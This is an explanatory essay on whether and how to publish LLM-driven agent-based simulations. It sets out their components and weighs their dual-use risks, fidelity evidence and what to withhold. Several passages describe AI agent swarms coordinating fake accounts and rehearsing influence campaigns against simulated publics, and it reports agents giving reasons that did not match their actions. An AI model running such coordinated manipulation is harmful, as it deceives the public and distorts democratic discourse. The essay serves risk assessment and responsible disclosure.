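# Publishing simulations of AI agents: dual-use risk and the choice of what to withhold

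## What a simulation of AI agents contains and why its details can be sensitive

An agent-based simulation is a computer program that represents a society, a market or some other system as a set of separate actors called agents. Each agent perceives part of its surroundings and acts. The program works out the consequences, and the agents act again in the changed surroundings. Researchers specify the agents and then look for patterns in the whole system, such as a price crash or a second epidemic wave, that nobody wrote into any one agent. *Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, traces the method through sociology, economics, ecology and epidemiology. Health officials in many countries, for instance, have used the simulator Covasim to forecast epidemic trends and compare interventions.

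For most of the method's history, researchers wrote the agents' behaviour by hand, as fixed rules, decision trees or equations. In the last few years, many have used a large language model instead. The program gives the model a description of the agent's situation and a persona (a short account of who the agent is), and the model writes what the agent does next. Agents can now bargain, persuade or lie in ordinary language without a script. But the modeller's assumptions become harder to find, because a prompt written in ordinary prose may play the role that an equation did in an older model. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that removing explicit rules only moves the assumptions into prompts, turn-taking and interfaces.

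Some of these simulated worlds are built to study harm, such as extremism in an online community, corruption in a government, or a coordinated influence campaign. Anyone who publishes one needs a list of its parts to decide how much to release.

### One step, in order

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, borrows its design from tabletop role-playing games, in which players say what their characters attempt and a Game Master decides what happens. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) uses it to simulate government, with agents representing institutions such as a treasury or a parliament.

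1. The agent observes. The program selects, from everything true in the simulated world, the part that this agent may see. In the government simulation that is the institutional setting, the current state and the recent history of events.
2. The agent policy proposes an action. The policy is the model, prompts and memory that choose the agent's next action, and its output is text: the treasury asks parliament for an early vote on the budget, say.
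3. The environment, meaning everything in the simulated world outside the agents, accepts or rejects the proposal. The government simulation has a consent check here, which prevents one agent from unilaterally forcing another to act.
4. A transition rule computes the next state of the world from the present state and the agents' actions. *ID-RAG* (2025), a paper on keeping agents' personas consistent, describes Concordia's Game Master as the environment's "state transition function" for this reason.
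5. The program records a score. In the government simulation a judge model, which is a language model used to rate content or behaviour, applies a rubric to fixed-length stretches of the transcript and looks for failures of integrity.

The fourth item, the transition rule, can take very different forms. Vezhnevets and colleagues let the designer write it in Python, leave it to the Game Master's language model, or combine the two. When a language model determines the transitions, the rule consists of a prompt and a particular version of the model, and there may be no line of code that states it.

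The first and third items deserve as much attention as the fourth. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) divide a simulator into environment, agents, engine and evaluation. They ask researchers to specify separately how the program filters the world for each agent and how it turns an intended action into an event. They note that agents' behavior can depend strongly on how much the agents can see.

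### The same parts in symbols

Li and Tao give a general definition that covers most simulators of this kind. For a fixed number of agents N and a fixed number of steps T, a simulator is the tuple (an ordered list of parts)

Sim = (E, G, C, {Mᵢ, Oᵢ, Aᵢ, Pᵢ, Uᵢ, Rᵢ} for i = 1 to N, D₀, Sch, Vis, Tr)

The first two columns below follow their definition. The third column is an addition that sorts the symbols into the kinds of component that matter when someone publishes a simulation.

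| Symbol | In words | Kind of component |
|---|---|---|
| E | The possible states of the environment: policies, institutions, resources, enforcement | State |
| G | The possible states of the network that links the agents | State |
| C | Outside conditions, such as events and scenario settings | Initialisation material, where the researcher fixes it in advance |
| Mᵢ | The possible mental states of agent i: beliefs, preferences, memory | State; the memory also feeds the agent policy |
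| Oᵢ | What agent i can observe | Architecture |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Architecture |
| Pᵢ | The policy, which draws an action given the agent's observation, mental state and language-model configuration | Agent policy |
| Uᵢ | The function that updates agent i's mental state | Transition rule |
| Rᵢ | The reward function: how incentives, costs and enforcement turn actions into social consequences | Scoring parameters |
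| D₀ | The distribution that supplies the starting environment, network and mental states | Initialisation material |
| Sch | The scheduler, which picks the agents allowed to act now | Rule for turn-taking |
| Vis | The visibility mechanism, which settles who sees what | Rule for exposure |
| Tr | The transition, which produces the next environment and network | Transition rule |

A run starts with a draw from D₀. At every step Vis hands out observations, Sch picks the active agents, each active agent's Pᵢ chooses an action, the functions Uᵢ revise the mental states, and Tr moves the world on:

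(eₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁) ~ Tr( · | eₜ, gₜ, cₜ, aₜ)

The lowercase letters stand for the actual environment, network, outside conditions and actions at time t. The sign ~ means that the simulator draws the result at random from the distribution on the right. A deterministic rule is the special case with only one possible result.

The formalism matches working simulators only loosely in places. Accepting or rejecting an action has no symbol of its own, so it has to be represented in Aᵢ (the action is unavailable) or in Tr (the action has no effect). The tuple includes Rᵢ, but none of the five operations in a step calls it, and Li and Tao leave implementations to each application. The tuple also has no measure of the final result. Scoring is therefore the part the formalism specifies least, and an author who uses it to describe a simulation still has to explain where the scores go.

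### Three agents and a rumour

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo share a public message board. The environment state is a list of who believes a certain rumour, and at the start only Ada does. Under the agent policy, believers post the rumour at every step and non-believers stay silent. The environment accepts every post and everybody sees it. Under the transition rule, a non-believer becomes a believer if the number of posts others made during the step reaches that agent's threshold, and nobody stops believing. The final score is the number of believers after two steps.

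In the first run Ben's threshold is 1 and Cleo's is 2. In the second run Ben's threshold is 2 and nothing else differs.

| Run and step | Who posts | Ben | Cleo | Believers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, step 1 | Ada | 1 post, needs 1: joins | 1 post, needs 2: no change | Ada, Ben |
| First run, step 2 | Ada, Ben | Already believes | 2 posts, needs 2: joins | Ada, Ben, Cleo |
| Second run, step 1 | Ada | 1 post, needs 2: no change | 1 post, needs 2: no change | Ada |
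| Second run, step 2 | Ada | 1 post, needs 2: no change | 1 post, needs 2: no change | Ada |

The first run ends with a score of 3. The second ends with a score of 1 and would stay there, since the state has stopped changing. Both runs share one simulation architecture, which means the parts and how they connect, without the exact rules and numbers needed to run them. Here the parts are three agents, a board, a list of believers, and a rule that compares a count with a threshold. Someone who knows only the architecture cannot tell whether the rumour spreads, because that depends on the low-level rule, and in this case on a single digit of it.

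The example is a small version of a well-known result in sociology. Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, retell his demonstration with two crowds of 100 people. In the first crowd, the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number, and everyone ends up joining in. The second crowd is identical except that the person with a threshold of 1 now has a threshold of 2, and only the person with a threshold of 0 acts.

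Not every number in every simulator has such a large effect. When Macy and Evtushenko let individuals sometimes deviate from their thresholds, at an average error rate of about 3 per cent in one setting, the extreme sensitivity largely vanished. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so simulations built on them may be closer to the case with errors than to the one without. The only way to find out how much a number matters in a given simulator is to run the simulator repeatedly with different values of that number.

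Starting conditions can matter as much as rules. If the second run's thresholds stay the same but Ben believes the rumour from the beginning, Cleo joins at the first step. Sarangi and colleagues note that full-scale simulators can also behave differently under different initialisations, even with every other component fixed. They say initialisation includes personas, the pattern of connections, seeded memories, the first content in the feed, random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance draws) and any history before the run begins. Li and Tao point out that a researcher who pastes the scenario into every agent's prompt has already decided that everybody knows about the event at time zero, which may settle much of the outcome in advance.

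### State updates, phase gates and two kinds of score

Researchers use "transition rule" for both state updates and phase gates. A state update, like the rule in the rumour example, changes what is true of the agents or their world. A phase gate determines when a simulated process moves from one stage to the next. For example, a phase gate could allow a fourth agent, a fact-checker, to post only once two people believe the rumour. It would change who may act from then on without changing anyone's belief. In the first run this gate opens after step 1, and in the second it never opens. In Li and Tao's notation, the current stage would be one entry in the environment state, and the gate would be the part of Tr that alters this entry. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of rule in *IO Factory*, a simulator of influence campaigns. If such a paper said "the transition rules are in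 the appendix", a reader would not know which kind the appendix contains.

"Scoring" is similarly ambiguous. In the rumour example, the number of believers at the end measures the final result, and replacing it with another measure would not change any event in the run. But if a judge model rates the persuasiveness of each post between 0 and 1, and the transition rule adds up those ratings instead of counting posts, a post rated 0.4 no longer converts Ben. Changing the judge's rubric can then change the events themselves. The weights, thresholds and rubrics that turn events into effects or results are all scoring parameters, but only some of them affect what happens in the simulation.

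A score affects the simulation, rather than only measuring it, if switching it off and repeating the run with the same random draws changes the log of events. The rubric in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* appears to be only a measure, since an independent judge applies it to transcripts and the Game Master's prompt encodes no preferred outcome. Olejnik and colleagues use a judge whose readings feed into the update, and a separate final measure.

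### Dual use, as a tool and as a rehearsal

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes simulations as dual-use, meaning that they could bring substantial social benefit but could also be used in harmful ways. The idea is older than language models and has been a concern in nuclear research and the life sciences for decades. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulated crowd at a large event. Planners can use the simulation to find weak points in an evacuation before any emergency, and an attacker can use it to find where disruption would do the most harm. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which defends the use of such simulations, also acknowledges that they "can be used for benefit or harm".

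Debates about dangerous publications in computing usually concern a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it) or a software exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a particular program). Both are mainly tools that someone runs to cause harm, through the model's output or the intrusion. Parts of a simulation can be misused in the same way. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) warns that methods for imitating real users could produce networks of fake accounts that seem to belong to diverse, authentic people. Its fine-tuned models performed strongly with only five to ten examples of a user's past behaviour, which an imitator could collect from public posts. The paper reports no case of such misuse, but turning a simulated user into a fake one would take little extra work, because the agent writes the same text in both cases.

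A simulation can also be used to rehearse a plan. Because it scores each attempt and can be reset, somebody can try many variants and keep the best before doing anything that a platform or the police could notice. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), which places extremist agents in simulated communities to test how robust those communities are, warns that similar methods could help someone optimise extremist prompts or identify "high-impact injection points", the places where an intervention has most effect. Luo and colleagues list the same ability to rehearse scenarios among the attractions of simulations for policymakers.

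The line between a tool and a rehearsal space is not perfectly sharp, since an attacker can also try out an exploit on a private copy of the target. But a copy of a program behaves as the original does, while a simulated population may behave differently from the real one. Fidelity is how closely a simulation's behaviour matches that of the people or systems it represents. Li and Tao stress that lifelike transcripts are poor evidence of fidelity, because an agent can sound like a voter while deciding in a way no voter would. Rehearsing in a low-fidelity simulation may therefore mislead an attacker. This lowers the risk without removing it, since someone who can tolerate several failed attempts may accept a rough guide that a health ministry ought to refuse.

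The two uses also require different parts of the simulation. Somebody who wants to run the agents against real people needs the agent policy (the prompts, the model settings, perhaps the personas) but has little use for the transition rules, because the real world determines what follows from each action. For a rehearsal, the transition rules, the scoring parameters and the initialisation material matter most, because they determine the feedback a plan receives.

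## Working out who could misuse a simulation and what publication adds

Running a simulation's agents or rehearsing in its world requires working software, but a reader can learn tricks from published transcripts, or recognise a real person in a persona, without running the software. An author therefore has to trace each misuse separately, from the kind of person who might attempt it to the harm it could cause, and note what that person would still lack after downloading everything.

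### Four routes to misuse

Message testing uses the simulated public as a trial audience. The likely user is a professional campaigner in a state propaganda office or a firm it hires, because testing is worthwhile only for somebody who will send many messages. This user needs the transition rules, the scoring parameters and a population to run them on. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of this kind for security research. They compared three types of influence campaign in a network of 1,000 agents, varied the share of accounts the attacker controlled from 0 to 45 per cent, and ran each configuration five times with different random seeds. They measured how many ordinary agents read the campaign's posts and how far those agents' beliefs then moved. A real campaigner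 would want the same comparison, but its results are only weakly linked to how a real audience would respond. A language model generates each agent's beliefs by answering questions in the agent's persona, given the posts the agent has read. The score therefore measures the model's prediction of what such a person would think. The campaigner would also still need real accounts and followers.

Someone could instead keep the simulated attackers, discard the simulated public, and use the agents' planning to run real accounts. A small group without skilled programmers has the most to gain, since a state agency can write its own planner. The group would need the agent policy, including whatever lets several agents coordinate. It would still lack accounts that a platform will not suspend, software to connect the agents to the platform, and a replacement for the simulator's feedback. In *How Malicious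 AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect groups of agents to refine their messages by constant experiment, but say such systems cannot improve without measurable feedback. On a real platform, the agents would have to get that feedback from likes, replies and shares.

Searching transcripts for ways round the rules takes no computing, only the logs. The reader might be a spammer, a banned user, or an official who wonders what an auditor would overlook. But a trick that fooled a simulated moderator might not fool a real one. Real investigators can draw on the timing of posts and on shared servers, as Olejnik (2025) points out in *AI Propaganda Factories*, and a transcript of text contains neither. The agents' own explanations may also mislead a reader who wants to learn why a post escaped a flag. In *MOSAIC*, a simulator of a social network, Liu, Le and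 colleagues (2025) asked agents to give a reason for each action and found that the reasons often did not fit the actions. Of the reasons for ignoring a post, 77.8 per cent were positive in tone, and so were 13.5 per cent of the reasons for flagging one as misinformation.

Publishing personas creates a different problem, because they may contain true information about real people. To build realistic agents, Liu and colleagues surveyed 204 people about their age, religion, ethnicity, income and politics, as well as meaningful events in their lives, where they had lived and how they handled money. They describe the data as anonymised, but a few such details in combination can identify a person. Anyone who publishes such personas therefore has to consider a harasser, fraudster or political contractor who wants to target the people behind them. This user needs only the initialisation material,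 but would still have to identify the person and find a way to reach them. Wealthy actors may have other ways to target people. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report in *Cheap Tricks* that a leak revealed claims by GoLaxy, a Chinese company, to identify user profiles and tailor messages to them with AI, although they had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign that sophisticated. An organisation with its own profiling system would gain little from 204 published personas, but one determined stalker could use them to do serious harm to the people surveyed.

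### Whether the useful part and the dangerous part come apart

Luo and colleagues argue that simulations of whole populations contain no part useful only for misuse that an author could delete before publishing the rest. For example, a government could use a simulation of how immigrants behave to find out which support policies improve employment, housing or access to health care. A government hostile to immigrants could use the same simulation to find out how they respond to enforcement, and then choose the strategy that excludes the most people. Both governments want an accurate account of how people react to what is done to them, so any improvement in accuracy helps both. On this view, the difference between the two uses lies in the power that the user holds over the people simulated. Luo and colleagues therefore propose limits on the conditions under which simulations may inform decisions,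 not on the technology itself.

The argument is brief and draws on earlier writing about the misuse of language models in general, without a documented case involving a simulation. It is convincing for message testing, where the prediction is all a user needs, but much less so for the other routes. A health ministry studying how a rumour spreads doesn't need the prompts that coordinate fake accounts, and it can usually do without the life story of a real survey participant. So an author may be able to separate some components from the rest, even if the predictive core has to be published whole or not at all.

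The immigration example poses a different problem because the misuser is a government, which would pass most checks an author could run on people who ask for access.

### Judging how likely a misuse is

A route to misuse shows that the misuse is conceivable. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, AIES 2024) proposes questions for judging whether a particular malicious use of an AI system is also likely. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. Goldstein and Sastry wrote the framework for general-purpose AI systems and excluded tools designed for one narrow task, so applying it to a simulation goes beyond its original scope.

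Misuse is plausible if anyone can use X for Y at all. Researchers usually test this by red-teaming, which means taking the part of an adversary and trying. A single success shows that the misuse is plausible. Failure is harder to interpret because a better prompt or an extra tool might have produced a success. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, treating the misuse as plausible if X comes close to doing Y.

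Performance is how well X does Y. It covers quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, and above all improvement over the other tools an attacker could use. Goldstein and Sastry give an example from biology. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result attracted policymakers' attention. But nobody had checked whether a search engine would have helped the students as much, and later studies that made this kind of comparison had less clear results. Researchers can sometimes measure performance in the field without doing much harm. In an experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written by people and by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few per cent less often.

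Observed use concerns whether people actually use X for Y. The evidence comes from companies that monitor their own systems, journalists, open-source investigators and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording exactly what was done, by whom and how often. They also warn that detected cases may differ systematically from undetected ones.

Message testing is a good route to try this on. It is plausible, since Buitrago López and colleagues have compared campaigns in a simulator and obtained different scores for reach and belief change, but how well it performs is in doubt. A campaigner wants to know which of two messages will do better with real people, so the test is whether the simulator ranks messages in the same order as a real audience does. A researcher could run that test harmlessly on old public-health appeals whose results are on record. The comparison should include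 easier options, such as asking a language model which appeal is better.

Liu and colleagues partly tested whether their agents behave like people. They showed 30 social media posts to their 204 participants and to 204 agents with matching personas. People averaged 5.74 likes, 1.64 shares and 3.23 comments per post, while agents averaged 3.57 likes, 0.84 shares and 5.10 comments. Only the difference in shares was statistically significant, and only narrowly, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents closely mirror people. That conclusion seems too strong, because a test with so few posts can easily miss a real difference, and the agents shared about half as much as the people did. More importantly, an average over all the posts does not show whether people and agents favoured the same ones, which is the only thing a campaigner would want to know.

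Evidence of observed use adds little to the assessment of message testing. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, of the analysis company Graphika, reviewed publicly documented influence campaigns that used AI. The common uses they list are impersonating news outlets and public figures, producing content faster, and exploiting trending topics with sensational material. Rehearsal is not on the list, but its absence is weak evidence because somebody who tests messages on a private computer leaves nothing on a platform for an investigator to find. Olejnik makes the same point about language models that people run on their own machines. For message testing, the framework therefore leaves an author with one open question, about performance, which waiting for incidents will not settle.

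### What is already public

Marginal uplift is the help a publication gives beyond what its user could already obtain. Estimating it begins with a search for substitutes, and simulated social networks have at least two obvious ones. OASIS, open-source software that Yang, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, simulates platforms modelled on X and Reddit with up to a million agents. MOSAIC is a smaller open-source simulation whose agents follow one another and can like, share, comment on or flag posts. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues started with 50 agents, added up to two more at each of 40 steps, fed in true and false news stories, and compared several ways of checking facts. MOSAIC's agents run on a commercial model by default, but the software also accepts models whose weights anyone can download.

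Anyone who wants a generic simulated public can therefore already get one. Publishing another generic simulator, whatever its topic, adds little to what is available, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

The comparison has to be between components, however. MOSAIC offers a network, a feed and a population of users who react to news, but its published experiments have no team of hostile agents that pick a target audience and coordinate their replies. If the new part of a paper is such a team, MOSAIC can't be used to judge what that part adds. The closest substitute is the kind of system Olejnik describes, in which small open-weight models on a powerful laptop keep up consistent political personas and hold conversations without human input. His results show that the basic capability is within reach of individuals, which lowers the uplift from another set of persona prompts. But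 he also found that the design of the persona and the rules around it shaped the output more than the choice of model did. If that is right, well-made prompts are scarcer than capable models, and a paper that prints its prompts helps a would-be misuser more than one that names its model.

The argument that something is already public also gets weaker the more often people use it. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next author, who can then truthfully say that their own small step adds almost nothing. Ten such steps may add up to something nobody would have released all at once. An author can guard against this by comparing the new work with what was public a few years ago as well as with last month's releases.

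### What actually limits attackers

Publication adds little if it helps attackers with a task that was never an obstacle, and looking for substitutes doesn't show which tasks are obstacles. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make this case for computer crime in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They suggest that attackers adopt a tool when it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, demands little expertise or helps them get past defences. Using a language model to write fraudulent emails seems to do all four. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reports of phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money) in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group's count dropped suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that had given away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that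 writing the email is probably not what holds phishers back. They acknowledge that criminals may instead be slow to take up new tools, and their figures end too early to rule this out.

Cormac Herley proposed that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. If he is right, a benchmark that rewards fluent, convincing emails would measure something these attackers do not want. A simulator's score for persuasiveness could be irrelevant for the same reason.

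Influence campaigns also appear to have a bottleneck that AI has not removed. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but the quality of the material stayed low and its reach among genuine users stayed limited. CopyCop, a campaign linked to Russia, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its posts received minimal engagement. However, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference credited the same campaign with very high visibility, so there is some disagreement about how to measure success. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also rely on publicly visible figures and on campaigns that were detected.

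If these findings are broadly right, attackers have plenty of text but too few people who care about it. Publishing prompts that only generate more posts is then probably harmless. Publishing prompts for message testing could help attackers more, because the purpose of message testing is to find messages that people will pass on, which real influence campaigns have failed to do. How much it would help depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces people's responses.

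### The evidence on fidelity

The broadest evidence comes from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a systematic audit of social simulations that use language models. It first reviewed 39 papers and drew up six principles for simulations that claim to resemble human society. It then searched four databases, found 2,575 records after removing duplicates, and selected 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The audit was registered in advance and coded each study against fixed rules. The percentages below exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

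| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, outlook or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, and not to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update an internal state over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts do not tell agents to show the behaviour under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
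| Realism | The researcher compares results with data on real people, and not only with a theoretical model | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six, and 91.1 per cent clearly broke at least one. To test for unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent language models and asked them to guess the simulation's purpose. The models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50.8 per cent in the pilot review, which used older models. The auditors take the rise as a sign that more capable models are less suitable as stand-ins for people, though the two figures come from different sets of studies.

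The same six models judged whether the prompts steered the agents, and flagged 50.6 per cent of them. This figure is less reliable, because the models' agreement with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations averaged only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and the models tended to count ordinary personality descriptions as steering. But poor reporting could make the figure too low, since studies that do not release their prompts may contain undetected violations, so the auditors regard their compliance rates as upper limits.

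The auditors also repeated five published experiments, changing each to follow the principles. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the average share of agents who believed the false story fell from about 56 to 33 per cent. In another experiment, the original prompt told agents who was friends with whom, and 60.7 per cent of groups of three settled into the pattern that a classic theory of friendship predicts. The share dropped to 34.4 per cent when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. Messages passed along a chain became distorted faster without an instruction to be accurate, and agents followed the majority less when they heard opinions in a discussion than when they read a tally. The fifth experiment, on how networks grow, showed no statistically distinguishable difference. Because the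 auditors picked papers that broke the principles and came with complete code, the four changed results out of five can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole field.

The principles test whether a simulation supports the scientific claim that human-like behaviour arose without the researcher putting it there. A campaigner does not care where the behaviour came from. If real people do favour news that fits their beliefs, agents instructed to do the same might predict them rather well, even though the study would fail Minimal-Control. Realism is the principle closest to a campaigner's concern, but failing it means that nobody compared the simulation with real people, so the simulation's fidelity is unknown rather than shown to be poor. The 31 studies of information diffusion and misinformation, the kind most relevant to influence campaigns, did much better on Realism, at 69.0 per cent,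 than the field as a whole.

Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence of a mismatch. Earlier research showed that false news spreads faster than true news among people, but false news did not spread faster among their agents, even without fact-checking. In the unmoderated run with GPT-4o, 450 true posts received 84 shares and 50 false posts received 2, or roughly 0.19 shares per true post and 0.04 per false one. Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes commercial models reluctant to pass on doubtful claims. Someone who used these agents to test how far false stories would spread among people would get the wrong answer. However, a different model might behave differently, and the model is the easiest part of such a simulator to replace. Today's low fidelity is partly due to the models available at the time of the experiments.

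### Low fidelity as a reason to publish

If a simulation does not predict real people, that reduces only some of the risks of releasing it in full. It makes the simulation somewhat less useful for testing messages. It does nothing to reduce the risk from personas, because a true detail about a survey participant stays true however badly the agent behaves. It also does little to reduce the risk of someone moving the agents to real accounts, where the real public replaces the simulated one and the simulated public's errors no longer matter.

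A bigger problem with arguing that a simulation is too inaccurate to be misused is that the same inaccuracy weakens the case for publishing it. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to test their detection systems before each election against high-fidelity simulations of swarms of hostile agents. Defenders rarely see the code behind a real swarm, so a simulation may be their only way to see how one would behave. But a platform that tuned its detectors on unrealistic attackers could become worse at spotting real ones, and more confident that it can. If a paper promises in its introduction to help defenders, then claims in its ethics statement that the simulation is too inaccurate to be misused, at least one of those claims is wrong.

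A low-fidelity simulation can still have benefits that don't depend on its agents behaving like people. Other researchers can check the paper's reasoning, students can learn the method, and engineers can find out whether a detection system copes with the volume of data. An author who relies on the low-fidelity argument should claim only benefits of this kind.

Low fidelity may also make a simulation less useful to defenders than to attackers, because an attacker can tolerate more failures than a public body can. It is also hard to establish how low the fidelity is. Luo and colleagues point out that people ordinarily check a forecast by comparing it with what happened, but that simulations are most useful for policies and crises that have not happened and may never happen.

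### When disclosure favours defence

The considerations so far show that publication can help people commit a misuse and can help others prevent it, so what matters is which effect is larger. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) describes factors that determine this. Two are whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether each side can absorb and apply it. The rest concern what defenders can do with the knowledge: whether an effective countermeasure exists, whether enough people will work on finding it, and how hard it is to spread to everyone who needs it.

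Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly in response to AI researchers' habit of borrowing conclusions from computer security, where disclosing a software flaw often favours defence because the maker can fix it and send the fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same for AI research. If a simulation exposes a badly written moderation rule, the platform can rewrite the rule, much as a software maker can fix a flaw. But there is no comparable fix when a simulation identifies which fears make people believe a rumour.

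A calculation with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose that publishing a simulator in full would save 20 defending teams 4 weeks of work each, and that each week saved produces 1 unit of benefit. The total benefit is 20 × 4 × 1 = 80. Suppose it would also save 2 hostile teams 4 weeks each, and that each of those weeks does 5 units of harm. The total harm is 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, so the benefit of publishing exceeds the harm. The table changes one assumption at a time.

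| Assumption | Benefit | Harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| A public substitute cuts every team's saving to 1 week | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| The substitute cuts only the defenders' saving to 1 week | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| No substitute, but each hostile week does 15 units of harm | 80 | 120 | −40 |

If existing software is an equally good substitute for researchers and attackers, it shrinks the benefits and harms of publication by the same factor. The decision then matters less, but the better choice stays the same. The existence of OASIS and MOSAIC can therefore show that little is at stake, but if they help both groups equally, they can't turn publication from a bad idea into a good one. The better choice could change if the existing software helped one group more, for example by meeting the needs of people who study rumours but lacking the hostile planner that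 an attacker wanted.

The harm per week can also reverse the result, and in the starting case it does so at 10 units. The other inputs can at least be investigated. An author can roughly count the research groups and platform teams working on the problem. To estimate the weeks saved, the author could ask a competent colleague to rebuild the component from public sources, and time the attempt. The number of hostile teams is more of a guess, though records of past campaigns give some idea.

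The evidence is mixed on how much harm a hostile team does with an extra week. Schroeder and colleagues report that field experiments on online manipulation find small changes in attitude, if any. They also report that the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. Judging by these findings, the harm per week could be close to zero. But the paper also cites laboratory studies in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. Schroeder and colleagues think human labour and slow revision limited the 2016 operation, and that AI removes those limits. An author who accepts the first body of evidence will publish, while one who gives more weight to the second may not, even if they agree on every other number in the calculation. Neither can measure the harm directly, but each can work out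 the level of harm at which their decision would change and say why they believe the true figure is above or below it.

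## Judging each component: rules, scores, starting material, prompts and logs

The calculation above treats a simulator as a single package, but authors can usually publish some parts and withhold others. For example, they can publish the transition rules without the logs, or the personas of ordinary users without the attackers' prompts. No settled standard exists for these choices. The five questions below are a synthesis with no official standing, although published work supports most of them.

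1. Does the component work outside the simulator? A prompt that makes an agent write propaganda can run on a real account. A rule that adds names to a list of simulated believers has no effect on real people.
2. Does it remove a step that attackers find hard? Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point about phishing applies here: help with a task that never held anyone back does little harm.
3. Is an equivalent already public? This is the question of marginal uplift, asked about one component at a time.
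4. Can someone rebuild the component from what remains in the paper? If so, leaving it out causes a delay at most.
5. Do reviewers need it to check the main claim? Li and Tao argue that interaction protocols, scheduling and the information agents start with can dominate a simulation's results. A reviewer who sees only the agents' conversations may therefore miss the real cause of a finding.

An author can release a component that neither works outside the simulator nor removes a hard step. If a component does either, withholding it is worth considering, but this will achieve little if an equivalent is public or readers could rebuild it. The author can privately show reviewers anything they need that is too sensitive to print. A component can also matter even if it is only used inside the simulator, because someone rehearsing a plan needs feedback, and good feedback is hard to get.

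### What an AI agent can rebuild from a paper

Leaving out the code used to be a real obstacle because someone had to rewrite it from the paper's description. AI agents can now do part of that work. In an early test, *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents write the code for 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and run the experiments. They divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best agent averaged 21.0 per cent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that human experts scored 41 per cent on PaperBench under comparable conditions, but it gives the best agent's score as 27 per cent, so its figures may cover a different selection of papers.

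Scores have risen since then. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports a mean of 73.7 on a variant of PaperBench that grades the code without requiring the experiments to run, compared with 19.8 for a basic agent. The basic agent's score comes from the 2025 paper, which used an older model, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the new method. Code that scores well on this variant may still fail when run.

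The most useful evidence for an author thinking of withholding code comes from *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). *RECLAIM* sorted 100 papers from a 2025 conference by what their authors had released, and chose one result from each paper in advance. An agent succeeded only if it ran its own experiment and obtained that result within a tolerance. Four agents tried each paper once. The best success rate was 41 per cent for papers with code, data and model weights, 27 per cent for papers without weights, and 15 per cent for papers without code. This comparison is observational, and papers without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The rates also probably understate what an attacker could achieve today, because the test excluded Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost.

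*RESCORE* (Bhat, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used agents to recover working simulations from 500 papers on control systems (the mathematics of steering machines). The agents succeeded for 40.7 per cent of the papers, at an estimated ten times the speed of a person. The usual obstacles were missing parameters and ambiguous details. If the same holds for social simulations, withholding parameter values may give more protection than withholding code.

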